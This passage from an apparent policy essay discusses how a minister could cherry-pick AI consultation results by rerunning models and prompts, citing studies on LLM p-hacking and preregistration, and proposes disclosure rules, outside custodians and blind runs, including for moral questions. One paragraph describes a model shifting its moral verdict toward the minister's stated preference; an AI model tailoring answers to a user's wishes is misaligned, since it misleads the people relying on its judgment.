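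The choice of model and prompt can change a study's conclusions. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) used 18 models to repeat 37 text-labelling tasks from published social science studies, then tested 2,361 hypotheses on the labels. By choosing among the models and a few paraphrased prompts, a researcher could obtain a false positive for 94.4% of the hypotheses with no true effect, and could reverse the effect in 68.3% of cases where there was one. Baumann and colleagues found such manipulation almost impossible to detect afterwards, and recommend that researchers register their settings in advance and report every combination they tried. *Prompt-Hacking* (2025) cites a similar warning by Morris against leaving out the number and history of unsuccessful prompts.

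In court cases, cost limits repeat consultations with human experts. Robertson notes that experts and lawyers each charge hundreds of dollars an hour, and that every new expert has to learn the case from the beginning. Asking an AI again costs almost nothing, so a rule has to limit repeat consultations instead.

Under his conditional disclosure rule, a litigant who uses a blinded expert's opinion at trial must reveal every other blinded opinion she obtained on the same question. If the first is unfavourable, she may keep it private and hire an ordinary expert instead. Gelbach agrees that disclosure makes mining less attractive but argues that it won't always prevent it. Courts could end mining by also excluding any opinion obtained that way, but they would lose any useful information in it. For AI runs, disclosing all of them seems better, because parliament can learn more from five honest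 answers than from one.

Even if the minister has to register the number of runs, she can first try twenty briefs on her own account, find one that produces a yes, and register that one. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, address this by having researchers register their prompts and settings, then run them on the first suitable model released afterwards, so that they can't test their prompts on it beforehand.

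They tested the idea on two tasks with known answers, using 20 models and 11 sets of prompts and settings. In one task, models judged whether peer reviews from 2020, before chatbots were widely available, were written by AI. In the other, they judged which of two days' food had fewer calories, and the later day had fewer in about half the pairs. When a combination of model and settings produced a false result, the same settings did not produce one with the next model in 17 of 23 cases on the first task and 32 of 44 on the second. Even when a simulated researcher chose the settings strategically, the method blocked at least 60% of false results. The median wait for a new model was 10.3 days, and a minister could easily wait that long.

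The benefit in the calorie study may come mostly from having one run that nobody selected, rather than from differences between models. Thomas and colleagues counted a result as false if the model chose the later day in at least 53% of about 100 pairs. Coin tosses would reach that mark about 31% of the time, so a fresh set of tosses would fail to repeat a false result about 69% of the time, close to the 73% in the study. The minister could still defeat the method with a brief that pushes every model the same way, so the method doesn't replace an independent drafter.

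### When the record stays in a drawer

Kyle's chat records became public because *New Scientist* requested them under the UK's freedom of information law. Willison (2025), in *Tips on prompting ChatGPT for UK technology secretary Peter Kyle*, quotes the magazine's view that this was probably the world's first test of applying such a law to chatbot records. Officials first refused the request because the records would include both personal and official conversations, then granted it (Law Society of Ireland, *FOI act could cover use of AI tools*, 2025). When someone else asked for the correspondence in March 2025, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology classed the information as already accessible elsewhere (*Response*, 2025).

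Disclosure of this kind depends on somebody knowing what to ask for, so the consultation record should have a publication date from the start, such as the day the minister announces the opening date. A chat log still can't show what she believed before she typed the question, or what she asked from another account.

Hiding an unfavourable answer does a different kind of harm from rerunning until a favourable one appears. Suppose the minister consults the AI once, blind, and publishes its answer only if it agrees with her. In the original calculation, a published agreement still means an 86% chance that she is right, because she asked only once. If the AI disagrees and she says nothing, her chance of being right is 27%, but parliament doesn't know that she asked. If parliament knew that every rail project has a consultation, it could treat her silence as a warning. The auditor can provide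 much of this benefit by publishing only that a consultation took place.

Publication can't make her take the answer seriously. She could go through every step and announce December anyway. She could also record a false first estimate, such as 50% when she believes 90%, to appear open-minded. A written reason for overruling the AI would at least let parliament question her, and scores kept over several projects would show whether she had been wise to overrule it.

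### What an outside custodian changes

A common way to make a record hard to alter with software is to publish a hash, a short code computed from a file, which will almost certainly no longer match if anyone changes the file. But as Huang and colleagues note of their own system, a matching hash doesn't prove that the contents are authentic. It also can't show that the minister didn't create nine other files and delete them. An outside custodian can rule out hidden official runs by starting every official run, rather than just receiving the results.

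| Failure | Best remedy | What a determined minister can still do | What outside custody adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| She has facts the AI lacks | Release them after the first estimate | Conceal an awkward fact | A dated record of what she disclosed |
| She picks the question, the drafter or the AI | Standard wording, with the drafter and the AI chosen at random | Avoid consultations that aren't compulsory | Consultations that start without her |
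| She reruns until she gets a yes | Fix the number of runs and publish them all | Rehearse in private | A complete set of official runs, and a later model she couldn't rehearse on |
| She hides or ignores the record | Fix a publication date and require written reasons | Publish the record and overrule it | A copy she can't edit or withhold |

Private rehearsal is the hardest of these to prevent, because anyone can use a public model. It helps her little if she controls neither the brief nor the timing. If she controls both, the official run may just repeat an answer she has already found, and a perfect record of that run would give parliament false reassurance.

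Custody also creates risks. An auditor who sees the minister's private doubts could leak them, and ministers who fear leaks may record bland estimates or stop writing down their reasons. The audit office could reduce that fear by keeping the first estimates sealed until the publication date. It would also have to be independent of the opposition, which would benefit from a damaging leak.

### Questions without an answer key

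Suppose the line could open on 1 December, but the station lifts won't be ready until May. The minister can open on time, which would exclude many wheelchair users for five months, or make everyone wait. The question is now what she ought to do, rather than what will happen.

Likelihood ratios and seed questions both rely on answers that somebody can eventually check. Even if moral questions have correct answers, there is no agreed list of them from past cases, so the auditor can't estimate the AI's accuracy.

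Suppose ten blind runs produce seven verdicts for waiting and three for opening. This split shows that the model tends to favour waiting under that wording, not that waiting has a 70% chance of being right. Several models may agree because they absorbed the same moral outlook from similar training.

The ten blind runs are more useful as a baseline. If the auditor then adds the sentence "The minister would prefer to open in December", and only three of ten new runs favour waiting, the model has responded to the minister's preference, since nothing about the lifts or the passengers has changed. The minister still can't tell which set of verdicts is better, but she has good reason not to cite the second as independent moral support. If the verdicts stay the same, stating her preference this way probably didn't sway them much, though the model could be consistently wrong.

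Murray Turoff's policy Delphi is a version of the Delphi method for questions like this. *The Delphi Technique* explains that it aims to produce the strongest possible opposing views on an issue, rather than consensus, so that policy makers can consider them all. A panel that ended in agreement might have failed if its members had only stopped mentioning the objections.

The minister could use the AI in the same way. The auditor would ask it, in separate sessions, for the best case for opening in December and the best case for waiting until May, and for the fact or principle that would most weaken each case. The auditor would still hide the minister's preference, because an AI that knew it might argue her side more strongly. An organisation of wheelchair users could then check whether the case for waiting was the one they would make, and a commuters' group could check the case for opening.

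Some of the disagreement may be factual. The case for opening might be based on the assumption that a replacement bus would delay wheelchair users by ten minutes, and the case for waiting on the assumption that it would delay them by an hour. A trial run of the bus would settle the question, so the auditor can put it through the ordinary blind procedure. If the delay is ten minutes, some people who wanted to wait may change their minds. Others will still object, whatever the delay, that a public railway shouldn't open to only some of the public.
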